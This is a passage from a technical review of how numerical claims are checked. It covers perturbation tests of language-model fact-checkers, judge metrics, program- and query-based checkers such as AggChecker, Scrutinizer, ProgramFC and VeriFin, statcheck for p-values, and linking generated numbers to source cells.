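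A similar problem appears when the alteration keeps the claim true. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning rejected 93% of the wrong ranges but accepted only 44% of the right ones, which means that much of its apparent success came from a tendency to reject ranges whether or not they were right. GPT-5 rejected 92% of the wrong ranges and accepted 73% of the right ones, which is much better evidence that it compared the values.

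The test varied the size of the error along with the form of the number. The program falsified numbers written in words by raising them 10%, but for rounded numbers it multiplied the original by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding. The false numbers in words were therefore usually closer to the truth, which may explain why models missed more of them. In one case, the program raised two figures for federal money per COVID-19 case, from about $300,000 to $330,000 and from $12,000 to $13,200. Gemini's response identified the differences but concluded that the claim was "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". Some human fact-checkers might agree, since the verdict depends on how much precision a claim needs.

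Aarnes and Setty also found that wrong answers came with longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B averaged 876 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) when it was wrong and 397 when it was right. In one extreme case, it wrote nearly 7,000 tokens about whether a claim of 34,000 veterans agreed with evidence of at most 23,000, and mentioned the lower figure 198 times. They call this overthinking, but harder claims may lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes.

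### A newer model and a small one with extra training

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Pro and also tried to fix the weakness by training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by training it further on examples of the task. They trained one version only on unaltered QuanTemp claims and another on equal numbers of unaltered and altered claims, covering all six alterations. The columns are the same as before, plus an average over all the falsified claims.

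| Model | Unaltered, accepted | Words | Rounding | Range | Random | Negative | Masked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1 | 86.1 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 90.1 | 39.2 | 17.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 87.0 | 27.3 | 8.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unaltered claims | 95.8 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all alterations | 93.2 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

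The version trained on unaltered claims shows most clearly what an ordinary test can miss. On the original test set, it accepted 95.8% of the true claims and rejected 96.7% of the false ones. But when the number in a true claim was changed, it rejected the new version less than 9% of the time. Its decisions must have depended mainly on something other than whether the number agreed with the evidence.

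Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to confirm the form of a claim rather than check it. Because the evidence comes from fact-checking sources, its subject or tone may also have hinted at the verdict, even without a summary. Changing the number in the claim leaves any such hints in place.

### Is a claim with a hidden number false?

Two of the six alterations, masked numbers and negative numbers, account for most of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures, though they make up only about a quarter of the falsified claims. Without them, GPT-5.4 Pro's average would rise from 74% to about 90%, and the small Qwen model trained on all alterations would average about 97%. Qwen's lead would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 7.

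It is debatable whether masking a number makes a claim false. In one altered claim, state offices bought "more than \$#########" in vehicles, while the evidence gives a figure of more than $11 million. Gemini filled in the amount from the evidence and answered "true". Aarnes and Setty count this as an error because the model completed the claim instead of checking it. But the masked claim does not state a wrong amount. A careful person would probably call it uncheckable as written, but the prompt did not allow that answer.

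The masked claim passes Valjakka and colleagues' factual standard because a row of symbols doesn't contradict anything. To apply their faithfulness standard, a checker first has to decide what the sentence claims.

Masks seem to have had little effect on GPT-5.4 Pro, which rejected 17% of the masked claims and 22% of the unaltered true ones. The lower bound on $p$ is therefore zero, which means the results are consistent with a model that never changed its verdict because of a mask.

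Training on other alterations doesn't transfer to masks either. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on the other five alterations, it rejected 95% to 99% of the claims altered in each of those ways but only 13% of the masked claims. It seems likely that a model has to be told that symbols count as false, because if masking tested the ability to compare numbers, a model that had become so good at comparing them should have done better.

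Examples in the prompt can also help a model reject altered claims. Aarnes and Setty added six short examples to the instructions, one for each alteration, all with the answer "false". One gave the capacity of Wembley Stadium as "######". With these examples, Qwen3-32B without reasoning rejected 68% of masked claims, up from 16%. Gemini with reasoning improved only from 17% to 26% on masked claims, but from 59% to 88% on negative numbers. It also became more likely to reject claims in general, since the share of unaltered true claims it accepted fell from 72% to 63%.

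Negative numbers are stronger evidence of a real weakness. "Inflation was -2.9%" is plainly false if inflation was 2.9%, but models often treated the minus sign as a misplaced hyphen and ignored it, as a lenient reader might. There are also few examples. In the 2025 test, one claim accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### What the training taught

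A model trained on many altered claims might learn to recognise the alterations without comparing any values. The reworded true claims test for this because they look altered but are still correct. The Qwen model trained on all alterations accepted 91.4% of these reworded claims, compared with 95.8% for the version trained on unaltered claims and 84.9% for the model without extra training. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 80.3%.

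So the loss was about four percentage points compared with training on unaltered claims. Even that comparison favors the model trained on unaltered claims, because it accepts nearly every claim that was originally true, even when the number has been changed. The 84.9% figure counts only the answers that a program could read as a verdict, and the model without extra training gave no readable verdict for about a tenth of these claims.

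The model's performance depends heavily on which alterations it is trained on. Training on random replacements alone produced a model that rejected 94% of the wrong ranges but accepted only 18% of the right ones, which Aarnes and Setty describe as a reflex to distrust the number. Training on the other five alterations produced a model that accepted 96.5% of the reworded true claims and rejected 95.6% of the falsified ones, a better balance than training on all six.

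They also give another argument that training taught the model to compare numbers. They grouped the altered claims by how far the new number was from the old one. Training raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the numbers were within 10% of each other, but by only 2.9 points when they differed by more than 100%. They argue that a model that merely spotted edits should improve equally on all of them or most on the conspicuous ones.

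This argument is weaker than it looks, because there was less room to improve on the large changes. For differences of more than 100%, training reduced the error rate from 3.3% to 0.4%, removing nearly nine errors in ten. For differences of up to 10%, the rate fell from 12.0% to 4.5%, removing about six in ten. Proportionally, training helped most with the large changes. The reworded true claims are better evidence.

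The improvement carried over to Spanish, although the extra training included no Spanish claims. Qwen3-8B rejected 97.1% of falsified Spanish claims, up from 73.7%. The earlier figure is unreliable because, before the extra training, the model gave no readable verdict on 75.6% of these claims, so the figure was calculated from only the remaining 175 of 717. On Spanish claims that stayed true, accuracy hardly changed, from 79.0% to 79.6%.

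The improvement did not carry over to changes in the evidence. VitaminC, a collection based on Wikipedia edits, pairs one claim with two versions of a sentence, from before and after an edit that changes a number. The model trained on altered claims was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the model without that training. When the edit should change the verdict, the model trained on altered claims judged both versions correctly in 54.5% of pairs, compared with 84.3% for the other model.

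For example, the model wrongly accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film grossed more than $25 million. Aarnes and Setty explain that the model checks whether two quantities are roughly equal, even when the claim states an inequality. Their falsified claims mostly moved a value away from the evidence, so checking for closeness was usually enough to catch them. A claim that a team "outscored" its opponent also states an inequality, and the two scores may be only a point apart.

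Training on both collections together removed this problem, and the combined model reached 98.3% on VitaminC and 98.2% on QuanTemp. Changing the prompt was less effective. An instruction that explained the mistake raised the pair score from 54.5% to 69.2%, but one that asked for step-by-step comparison lowered it to 46.2%. Under every prompt, the trained model gave only a verdict, while the original usually wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning first. Losing that reasoning may matter little for matching two values, but it matters more for a sum, which a model can do more reliably if it writes down the parts. A checker that runs code would use a program to calculate the sum.

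### Answers with more and more errors

A metric that can find one wrong number may still not score a text with several appropriately. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, along with reference answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer without changing its meaning, then made four more versions, each adding errors to the previous one.

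One answer is about American independence. The first faulty version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, the second changes the year to 1781, and the last has the colonies breaking away from Spanish rule. A good metric should give the paraphrase the highest score and the last version the lowest. The measure was the correlation between version number and score, where -1 is ideal.

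Six language models prompted as judges had correlations between -0.62 and -0.74. RAGAS, a toolkit whose correctness metric splits an answer and the reference into claims and compares them, reached -0.87. The comparison is not quite fair, because RAGAS used GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the judges. But splitting does seem to help, since Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of -0.74 as a judge and -0.83 when it only split the answers and an entailment model compared the claims.

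Part of the advantage may come from how the test works. The researchers spread the altered facts fairly evenly over the four faulty versions, and a claim-based metric roughly counts altered facts, so its score should fall in nearly equal steps. A judge that gave a very low score after two serious errors would do worse on this measure, although many readers would agree with that score. But a difference remains when only the order of the scores counts, with Llama at -0.86 as a judge and -0.94 in the claim-based system.

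The altered facts were mainly names, dates and descriptions that the reference states directly, so the results provide little evidence about calculated facts. The experiments also first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, and the models are older than that.

The independence example contains one derived error, apparently by accident. The original answer adds that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". The first faulty version moves the adoption to August 5 but leaves this sentence unchanged, which makes it false too, because July 2 is not two days before August 5. A checker can find that second error by subtraction, without looking at the reference. Altering a quarter score in a sports report but not the half-time total has the same effect. Researchers who count edits may therefore undercount errors.

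### Changing how much calculation a claim needs

The tests so far change whether a claim is true, and nearly all of them require a checker to find one value in the evidence and decide whether it matches, falls within a range or exceeds a limit. Aarnes and Setty note that their alterations don't cover unit conversion, date arithmetic, compound quantities or numbers in tables. High scores on these tests show that a model can compare values, as a metric must do to check a half-time score, but they don't show that it can work out the value to compare.

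To isolate the effect of calculation, a test would have to keep the source and the style of the claim constant and vary the number of steps. The invented quarter scores can supply an example:

| Additions needed | True claim | Falsified claim | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Suns scored 23 points in the second quarter | 27 points | 17% |
| One | The Suns scored 52 points in the first half | 61 points | 17% |
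| Three | The teams scored 98 points in the first half | 115 points | 17% |

The change stays at 17% in every row because Aarnes and Setty found that models miss small changes more often than large ones. Both columns of claims are needed because a metric that rejects any number missing from the source would wrongly reject the true totals too. If accuracy on pairs fell from row to row over many such examples, the extra additions would be the likely cause.

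None of the perturbation studies described here does quite this. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of lookups and calculations in company reports comes close, but its harder numbers were not the same as the easier ones and came from different passages. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a paper on checking numerical claims, annotators mark a claim as complex if it has more than one aspect to verify using multiple sources. That measures how many things a checker must look up, so a claim that needs two separate lookups would qualify even if it needs no arithmetic.

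One test seems at first to contradict the idea that calculation is harder to check. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 altered answers and asked language models to score them. When GPT-4-Turbo scored an answer and explained its score, 54% of the factual alterations left the score unchanged, compared with 25% of the reasoning alterations. The factual alterations include wrong names and numbers, while the reasoning alterations include wrong calculations, miscopied numbers, wrong units and wrong formulas.

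For the factual questions, the judge had no source and had to rely on memory. The mathematical questions contained the necessary numbers, and the answers usually showed their working. In the study's example of a calculation error, $2+3=5$ becomes $2+3=6$, which a judge can recognise as wrong without reading anything else. A sentence that says the Suns led 61-46 at half-time shows no working to check. When the judge was given a correct answer, it could look up the result instead of calculating it, and it gave full marks to only 11% of the factual alterations and 4% of the reasoning ones.

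Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal a weakness in calculation, because few of their items need any. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,000 claims from nine widely used datasets, and kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the official label. Most consisted of finding a passage and matching it to the claim. Checking a sequence of steps, a category that covers procedures such as recipes as well as calculations, made up at most about 0.9% of the items in any dataset. Dropping the mismatched verdicts probably removed some of the harder claims, so the true share could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to affect an overall score much.

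In one example, the document gives water's boiling point as 212F and the claim gives it as 100C. The largest MiniCheck model rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are the same. On claims made from school-level arithmetic problems, both a specialised model of that size and a much smaller one that the researchers had trained to write out its reasoning performed little better than chance. Wrong arithmetic accounted for only 43% of the smaller model's errors on these claims, and most of the rest came from excessive caution or from failing to combine sentences.

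Perturbation can serve as a metric as well as test one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that removes short stretches of text and uses the effect on the model to predict whether its answer was wrong. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. With a Llama model, it scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on two sets of factual questions and on DROP, a set of reading questions that often involve counting or subtraction. On arithmetic word problems, it scored only 0.74 to 0.76 across three models. This may be because a wrong sum can have no single phrase whose removal exposes it. The good result on DROP suggests that the number of steps matters more than whether a question involves arithmetic, but the sets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

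Financial documents suit tests of calculation because many of their figures are totals of others. The hardest errors in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) require cross-checking, for example when the text claims growth in passenger numbers but the table contradicts it. The paper reports that recent models still have significant difficulty with financial errors in general. *FinVerBench* (2026) is closer to a controlled test. It starts from a set of financial statements with consistent figures, changes exactly one figure by a chosen percentage and asks a model to detect the error.

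If a company reports in millions and the altered figure doesn't end in zeros like the others, a model can find it without adding up any figures. To guard against this, they also made a second version in which the altered figures are rounded like the rest. A model that does much worse on the rounded version was probably relying on the unrounded digits. The basketball example needs a similar precaution, because a claim that a team scored 115 points in a quarter is suspicious even without checking the table.

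An error that a test labels as a calculation error may have another cause. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examines a financial reasoning competition that sorted its entries' errors into structural, extraction and calculation errors. For one of the task's three rules, the value to be calculated follows directly from the reported one. The two joint winners each made 14 errors on that rule, but one made only three structural or extraction errors in the whole task, and the other only two. So at least 11 of the first winner's 12 calculation errors, and at least 12 of the second's 13, came from cases with no real arithmetic. A better calculator would not have prevented these errors, which make up at least 92% of the two winners' calculation errors.

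## Trials of checkers that calculate: queries, programs and code

An executable checker turns a claim into a query or a short program, runs it on the source data and compares the result with the claim. Programs add and rank accurately, so in principle a wrong half-time score is as easy to catch as a wrong name. Choosing what to calculate has turned out to be harder than doing the calculation.

### A worked example

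Suppose a company's report for 2025 states that "sales rose by about a third, the largest gain in five years". The source is this invented table, in millions of dollars:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 70 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 119 |
| Online sales | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 40 |

The check has five steps:

1. Find the claims. The sentence makes two, one about the size of the rise and one about its rank.
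2. Work out what they refer to. "Sales" probably means the top row, and the rise is from 2024 to 2025.
3. Write a program for each claim.
4. Run the programs on the table.
5. Compare each result with the claim, using a rule for how close is close enough.

In the programming language Python, steps 3 to 5 could look like this:

```python
sales = {2020: 50, 2021: 70, 2022: 77, 2023: 84, 2024: 90, 2025: 119}
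years = [2021, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025]

# "rose by about a third"
growth = sales[2025] / sales[2024] - 1
claim_1 = abs(growth - 1/3) <= 0.05

# "the largest gain in five years"
gain = {y: sales[y] - sales[y - 1] for y in years}
claim_2 = all(gain[2025] > gain[y] for y in years if y != 2025)
```

Sales grew by 32.2% in 2025, and the five yearly gains were 20, 7, 7, 6 and 29 million dollars, so both claims pass. But the program measures gains in dollars, and the sentence could also mean percentage gains. In percentage terms, sales grew faster in 2021 (40%) than in 2025, so the second claim would be false.

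The tolerance of five percentage points is also a choice. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) accepts a number if the calculated value rounds to it at any number of significant digits. Under that rule, 32.2% could appear as 32% or 30%, but not as 33%. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) lets the user set a maximum relative error. The relative error between one third and the calculated growth is about 3%, so the claim would pass with a limit of 5% and fail with a limit of 1%.

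### Finding the query behind a sentence

Jo and colleagues built AggChecker, a tool that marks doubtful numbers in an article much as a spell checker marks words. One of their test articles, about suspensions in American football, mentions four lifetime bans and adds that "one was for gambling". The article's data records lifetime bans as "indef" in the column for the number of games, rather than in a column of their own.

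AggChecker can find the right query without understanding the phrase. It collects column names and values that resemble words in the text, combines them into tens of thousands of candidate queries, and runs the most promising. It gives each candidate a probability based on how well it fits the wording, how closely it resembles the likely queries for other claims in the article, and whether its result rounds to the number in the text. Counting all suspensions for gambling gives 5. Counting only those marked "indef" gives 1, the number in the text, so that query becomes the most probable.

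Using the claimed number as a clue makes sense when most published numbers are right, but a false claim can then pass if some plausible query happens to return the same number.

Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 53 published articles and survey reports with 392 claims, 12% of them wrong. Without human help, it caught 70.8% of the wrong claims with a precision of 36.2%, or about 34 real errors among 94 flags. The query it ranked first was correct for 58.4% of the claims. It worked much better as an assistant. Eight people who could choose from its suggestions checked claims six times as fast as when they wrote database queries themselves. They also found every error, though the six articles in that test contained only three. The mistakes in the full collection would be easy for a proofreader to miss. One article reported donations to 64 candidates instead of 63, and another gave the share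 of self-taught programmers as 13% instead of 14%.

AggChecker's queries can count, add, average or find an extreme value within one part of the data. They cannot express a growth rate, which compares two parts. Karagiannis and colleagues needed growth rates for Scrutinizer, which they designed for the International Energy Agency. The agency's 2018 report on world energy has 661 pages and 1,539 statistical claims, each of which three experts had checked by hand. A typical formula gives the average yearly growth between a value $b$ in year $y_b$ and a value $a$ in year $y_a$:

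$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/(y_a - y_b)} - 1$$

Scrutinizer uses four classifiers to predict the table, row, columns and formula, then tries every way of putting the values into the formula. For the false claim that global electricity demand grew by 2.5% in 2017, it finds no combination that gives 2.5% but finds one that gives 3%, which it suggests as a correction.

The report's claims required 413 different formulas, and at least half of those occurred only once, so a classifier had little to learn from. In a simulation of checking the whole report from scratch, the classifiers' average accuracy was 47%. Scrutinizer therefore has experts confirm its predictions. In a trial with seven of the agency's checkers, those using Scrutinizer verified an average of 23 claims in 20 minutes, while those working by hand verified 7. The trial used only claims with the ten most common formulas. The assisted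 group rejected a few correct claims, but a majority vote of any three checkers removed those mistakes. Two of Scrutinizer's developers later entered the basketball task using only three formulas, which helps explain why their entry missed so much.

### Right verdicts from wrong programs

*TabFact* provided far more material for this research, with 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables. Paid workers wrote true statements, then altered them to make false ones. They were told to avoid vague words such as "few" and any statement that could not be judged from the table alone, so the dataset omits two of the main difficulties of checking real text.

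Its creators tested latent program search. The programs are "latent" because the training data records only whether each statement is true, not how to check it. For "there are three Democratic incumbents", a suitable program would keep the rows marked Democratic, count them and compare the count with 3. The search has about 50 functions like these and uses trigger words to choose among them. The word "more", for example, adds a test for "greater than". The search collects programs that return true or false, and a trained model picks the one that seems to fit the statement best.

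This method was right about 65% of the time, and so was a language model that only read the table as text. On the harder statements, which involve operations such as counting and ranking, the scores were 58.5% and 58.2%. People reached 92.1% on a smaller sample. Exact calculation gave no visible advantage, and a check of 100 statements suggests why. The system correctly matched names in the statement to cells in the table 58% of the time, and in those cases the search found a correct program 51% of the time. A correct program was therefore available for only about 30% of the statements. If the system had always picked it when available and tossed a coin otherwise, its accuracy would have been

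$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

At least a third of all the statements must have received the right verdict from a wrong program. Training encouraged this by treating every program that gave the right verdict as a good example. A correct true-or-false verdict is weak evidence that the program is correct, since a random guess would be right half the time. A later system, *Logic-level Evidence Retrieval and Graph-based Verification Network for Table-based Fact Verification* (2021), still searches for programs but passes their results as evidence to a trained model, which gives the verdict.

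Language models made it possible to write a program directly instead of searching for one. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes ProgramFC, in which the language model Codex writes the program's steps. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program checks Cameron's birthplace, asks who directed *Interstellar*, checks that person's birthplace and combines the answers. Another language model, FLAN-T5, carries out the steps that need reading.

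ProgramFC has no function for arithmetic, so its results show what planning can achieve without calculation. Pan and colleagues tested it on claims that require evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles, and supplied the correct evidence. It scored 75.7 out of 100 on the two-article claims, against 73.7 for FLAN-T5 without a program. Planning helped most on the four-article claims, which need the most planning. ProgramFC scored 66.8 on these and FLAN-T5 scored 58.1.

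Pan and colleagues examined 300 mistaken verdicts and found that every program Codex had written could run. But for claims that needed evidence from four articles, 77% of the programs contained the wrong questions or combined them wrongly, compared with 29% for claims that needed two. Codex also did poorly when a claim's wording did not reveal the steps needed to check it. For example, to check that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, a program has to compare the dates of his life with the date of the laptop's invention, but the claim mentions neither.

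### How much does running the code add?

Newer models can write working code for most simple claims, so researchers can compare the same model with and without running code. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on several collections. Models gave a verdict straight away, reasoned in words first, queried each claim's table in the database language SQL, or wrote and ran Python. The table below gives their accuracy in per cent on the harder TabFact statements and on SciTab, a set of 429 claims from computer science papers.

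| Collection | Model | Verdict only | Words | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 82.0 |
| TabFact | Qwen3-32B | 64.1 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| TabFact | Gemma3-27B | 58.6 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 73.6 |
| TabFact (400 statements) | GPT-4o | 73.2 | 87.8 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| SciTab | Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| SciTab | Qwen3-32B | 52.9 | 66.4 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
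| SciTab | Gemma3-27B | 53.6 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| SciTab | GPT-4o | 65.0 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement on TabFact came from having the models write out their reasoning. Running code added about two more points for the two strongest models and six for the smallest, but lowered Gemma's score. On SciTab, every model did worse with code than with written reasoning.

Some of that loss was due to clumsy use of the tools. On SciTab, Qwen3-32B tried to query the table for 90% of the claims, but only 42% of its attempts ran successfully. When Du and colleagues had a program rewrite the instructions, the same model's score with Python rose from 58.0 to 69.2, slightly above its best score with words, 68.8. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Current models make fewer coding mistakes, so they would probably lose less.

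Most of the remaining errors involved problems that better code would not have fixed. In a sample of 20 SciTab claims that Qwen3-32B got wrong while using Python, 14 had a problem with the claim or the data, such as no definition of "significant", information missing from the table or a wrong official answer. Six involved faulty code and three involved faulty reasoning. Some claims fell into more than one category.

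How much running code helps also depends on the size of the numbers. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 200 school arithmetic problems. It solved 95% of them whether it reasoned in words or wrote a program. When one number in each problem was replaced with a random number of up to seven digits, it solved 64% with words and 79.5% with a program. Calculating a half-time score only requires adding two small numbers, so running code may help a capable model only slightly.

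The largest reported gain comes from document auditing. In *LAVA*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at the Canadian bank BMO to check mortgage applications against several dozen business rules. They tested it on about 1,000 scanned documents, including tax forms and bank statements. When a rule involves arithmetic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a formula and a separate calculator evaluates it. Another language-model call then checks whether the formula fits the rule, and a rejected formula can be rewritten up to twice.

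When Shu and colleagues removed the calculator and the reviewer, 56% of the answers to one group of arithmetic rules failed to match the experts' answers exactly, compared with 7% when both were in place. For a second group, with fewer constraints on the calculation, the error rate was 10% without them and 5% with them. For rules without arithmetic, the rate hardly changed. Because they removed both at once, their test does not show how much each contributed.

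LAVA also depends on reading the page correctly, because its calculator is of little use if the model takes numbers from the wrong boxes. Its first stages convert each scan into text with markings that preserve the tables and the grouping of fields. When Shu and colleagues kept the calculator but replaced the marked-up text with plain text, the error rate for the first group of arithmetic rules rose from 7% to 48%. When they gave the model only images of the pages, it rose to 66%.

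### Company filings and the choice of formula

Long company reports make it harder to find the right numbers. *FinDVer* (2024), a collection of claims about such reports, includes a group that requires a model to find figures scattered through text and tables before calculating. Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission also file their main figures in XBRL, a format that labels each number with its meaning, period and unit, so a checker can use the labels instead of searching the text.

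Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use them to check answers that a language model has given to financial questions. Their system takes its formula from the question, from relationships declared in the filing or from a documented definition, but never from the answer under test. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the formula adds research costs of \$34,550 million and selling and administrative costs of \$27,601 million, giving \$62,151 million. If $\hat{v}$ is the calculated value and $v_c$ the claimed one, the answer passes if

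$$|\hat{v} - v_c| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is half a unit in the last place that the filing reports, or \$0.5 million here. Applied literally, this rule would reject the correctly rounded answer "\$62.2 billion", which Zhang and colleagues' rule for financial figures would accept. If VeriFin can't establish the numbers or the formula, it abstains.

On 600 questions whose answers had to be calculated, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers from the model Qwen3-30B and no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, a precision of about 66%. The test suits VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same declared relationships that the system uses.

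*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system on the same 600 questions and found a precision of 99.8%. On answers from financial agents (language models that look up data and calculate in several steps), its precision was 76.7%, compared with 56.4% for a language-model judge. Its advantage in precision was smaller on two collections where the evidence was only a passage and a table. Much of the success seems to come from the filed labels and declared formulas, not just the exact arithmetic.

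### When the formula never changes: statcheck

For statistical tests in scientific papers, the formula needed to check a result is already known. Psychologists usually report a test with three numbers: the test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so a program can recompute it. For example, if a paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .02", the p-value is wrong for the usual two-sided test, which gives p = .036.

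The program statcheck automatically checks whether reported p-values match their test statistics. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran it on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals for *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)*, published in 2016. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In one paper in eight, the mismatch may have changed whether a result was judged statistically significant.

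Some mismatches are not errors. The value .018, half of .036, would be correct for a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. statcheck can allow for this if the paper mentions one-sided tests. It has more trouble with corrections for multiple testing. A researcher who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three to reduce the risk of a chance finding, and so report p = .11 instead of .036. statcheck flags this as a serious inconsistency because the recomputed value is below the usual limit of .05 and the reported one is above it.

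Schmidt made this objection in 2016, in *Sources of False Positives and False Negatives in the STATCHECK Algorithm*. Statcheck is likely to flag a paper that properly corrects its p-values, but it passes one that wrongly omits the correction. Its arithmetic is right in both cases, but it checks only whether a p-value matches the reported test statistic, not whether the p-value needed correcting.

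Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues replied in 2017 with a study of statcheck's validity. Depending on the settings, the program caught between 85.3% and 100% of the inconsistencies and correctly passed between 96% and 100% of the consistent results. They acknowledged that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but found that these did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology.

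Both sides can be right, since a program can give a fair estimate for a whole field and still be unreliable about a single paper. If 50 of 1,000 results were inconsistent and statcheck performed at the lowest figure for each kind of accuracy, it would flag about 43 of the 50 and 38 of the 950 consistent results, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. Better settings would produce far fewer false alarms. The program also reads only results written in the standard style of the American Psychological Association, so it can't flag errors in results it doesn't recognise.

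### What exact arithmetic leaves unsolved

Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause, and only 2 began with an error of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. In 145, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the answer. In 32, the agent used a wrong definition, method or interpretation. The other 11 involved the wrong period or quantities that were not comparable. A language model assigned the categories and nobody checked them, but a few misclassified answers would not change the overall pattern.

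One agent used the wrong table of Walmart's income and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Another calculated one division's share of Caterpillar's revenue. It had retrieved both total revenue and the revenue of all reportable divisions, but it wrongly divided by total revenue and got 19.1% instead of 17.5%. Rerunning either calculation with the same figures would reproduce the mistake.

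Choosing the wrong data can even make a claim look better supported. In the invented sales table, online sales rose by exactly a third, from 30 to 40, and that was their largest rise in five years. A program that reads the online row by mistake therefore confirms both claims, and its result matches the first claim more closely than the correct row would. For this reason, *NumTrace*, a benchmark described by Guan and colleagues, scores a number's value separately from its company, concept, period and unit. In its audit of agents, most of the failing claims had an acceptable value but attached it to the wrong company, concept, period or unit.

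Vague words, such as "strong" for a first half in basketball, need a threshold before a program can test them. Karagiannis and colleagues give the example of a claim that the market for solar power "expanded aggressively" between 2000 and 2017. They take "aggressively" to mean growth by a factor of more than 100, but note that it could mean something else in finance or the car industry. For the energy report's claim that oil use in road transport "scarcely grows" after 2025, Scrutinizer calculates a yearly increase of 0.012 million barrels a day and leaves an expert to decide whether "scarcely" fits. That figure depends on how the years are counted. The formula counts both 2025 and 2040 and so divides the total increase by 16, whereas dividing by the 15 years between them gives 0.013.

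A checker can return an answer even when the data it needs is missing. If the sales table began in 2021, a program could calculate only four yearly gains, leaving out 2021, the year with the fastest growth. It might still confirm "the largest gain in five years". Similarly, a query that counts rows returns zero when the rows are absent. A checker therefore has to test whether the data covers the claim and abstain if it doesn't, as VeriFin does when it can't find a required figure. The drawback is that a person then has to check the claim.

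Some claims depend on the surrounding text as well as the data. A program can easily test whether Randolph was "the only other Grizzly in double figures", but only if it is given the names of the players mentioned in earlier sentences.

### Linking each number to its cell

Alternatively, the system that writes the text can record where its numbers come from, so that no checker has to guess later. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instruct a language model to write a reference to a data field in place of each value. Instead of "Portland", it writes a reference to the field for the visiting team's city, and a program fills in the value. The reader can point at a number in the finished text and see which cell it came from. A reference can also contain a calculation, such as the sum of a team's scores in the first two quarters.

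With this method, the model can't miscopy a number that it has linked, though it can choose the wrong field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the links in 20 basketball summaries and found that 99.8% were right with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. When they instead took each value in the finished text and searched for a matching field, less than half of the links were right, because the same number often occurs in several cells. At 99.5%, about one in six summaries with 40 links will contain a wrong link, if the mistakes are independent.

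Sixty people looked for inconsistencies in basketball summaries, some with the links and some without. Each planted error referred to a wrong field whose value was within two of the correct one. People took 20% less time with the links and felt slightly more confident, but they were equally likely to find the errors. Someone who points at a number still has to notice that the cell belongs to the wrong player or statistic.

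The words around the numbers remain unchecked. A model could write that the Grizzlies "led" 46-52 at half-time and link both numbers to the correct sums, even though the team was behind. To catch the error, a checker would have to turn "led" into a comparison and run it. The links would make that easier by identifying which numbers to compare, but they wouldn't help with a word such as "strong", which doesn't correspond to any cell.

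## Comparison with human annotators: language models as judges

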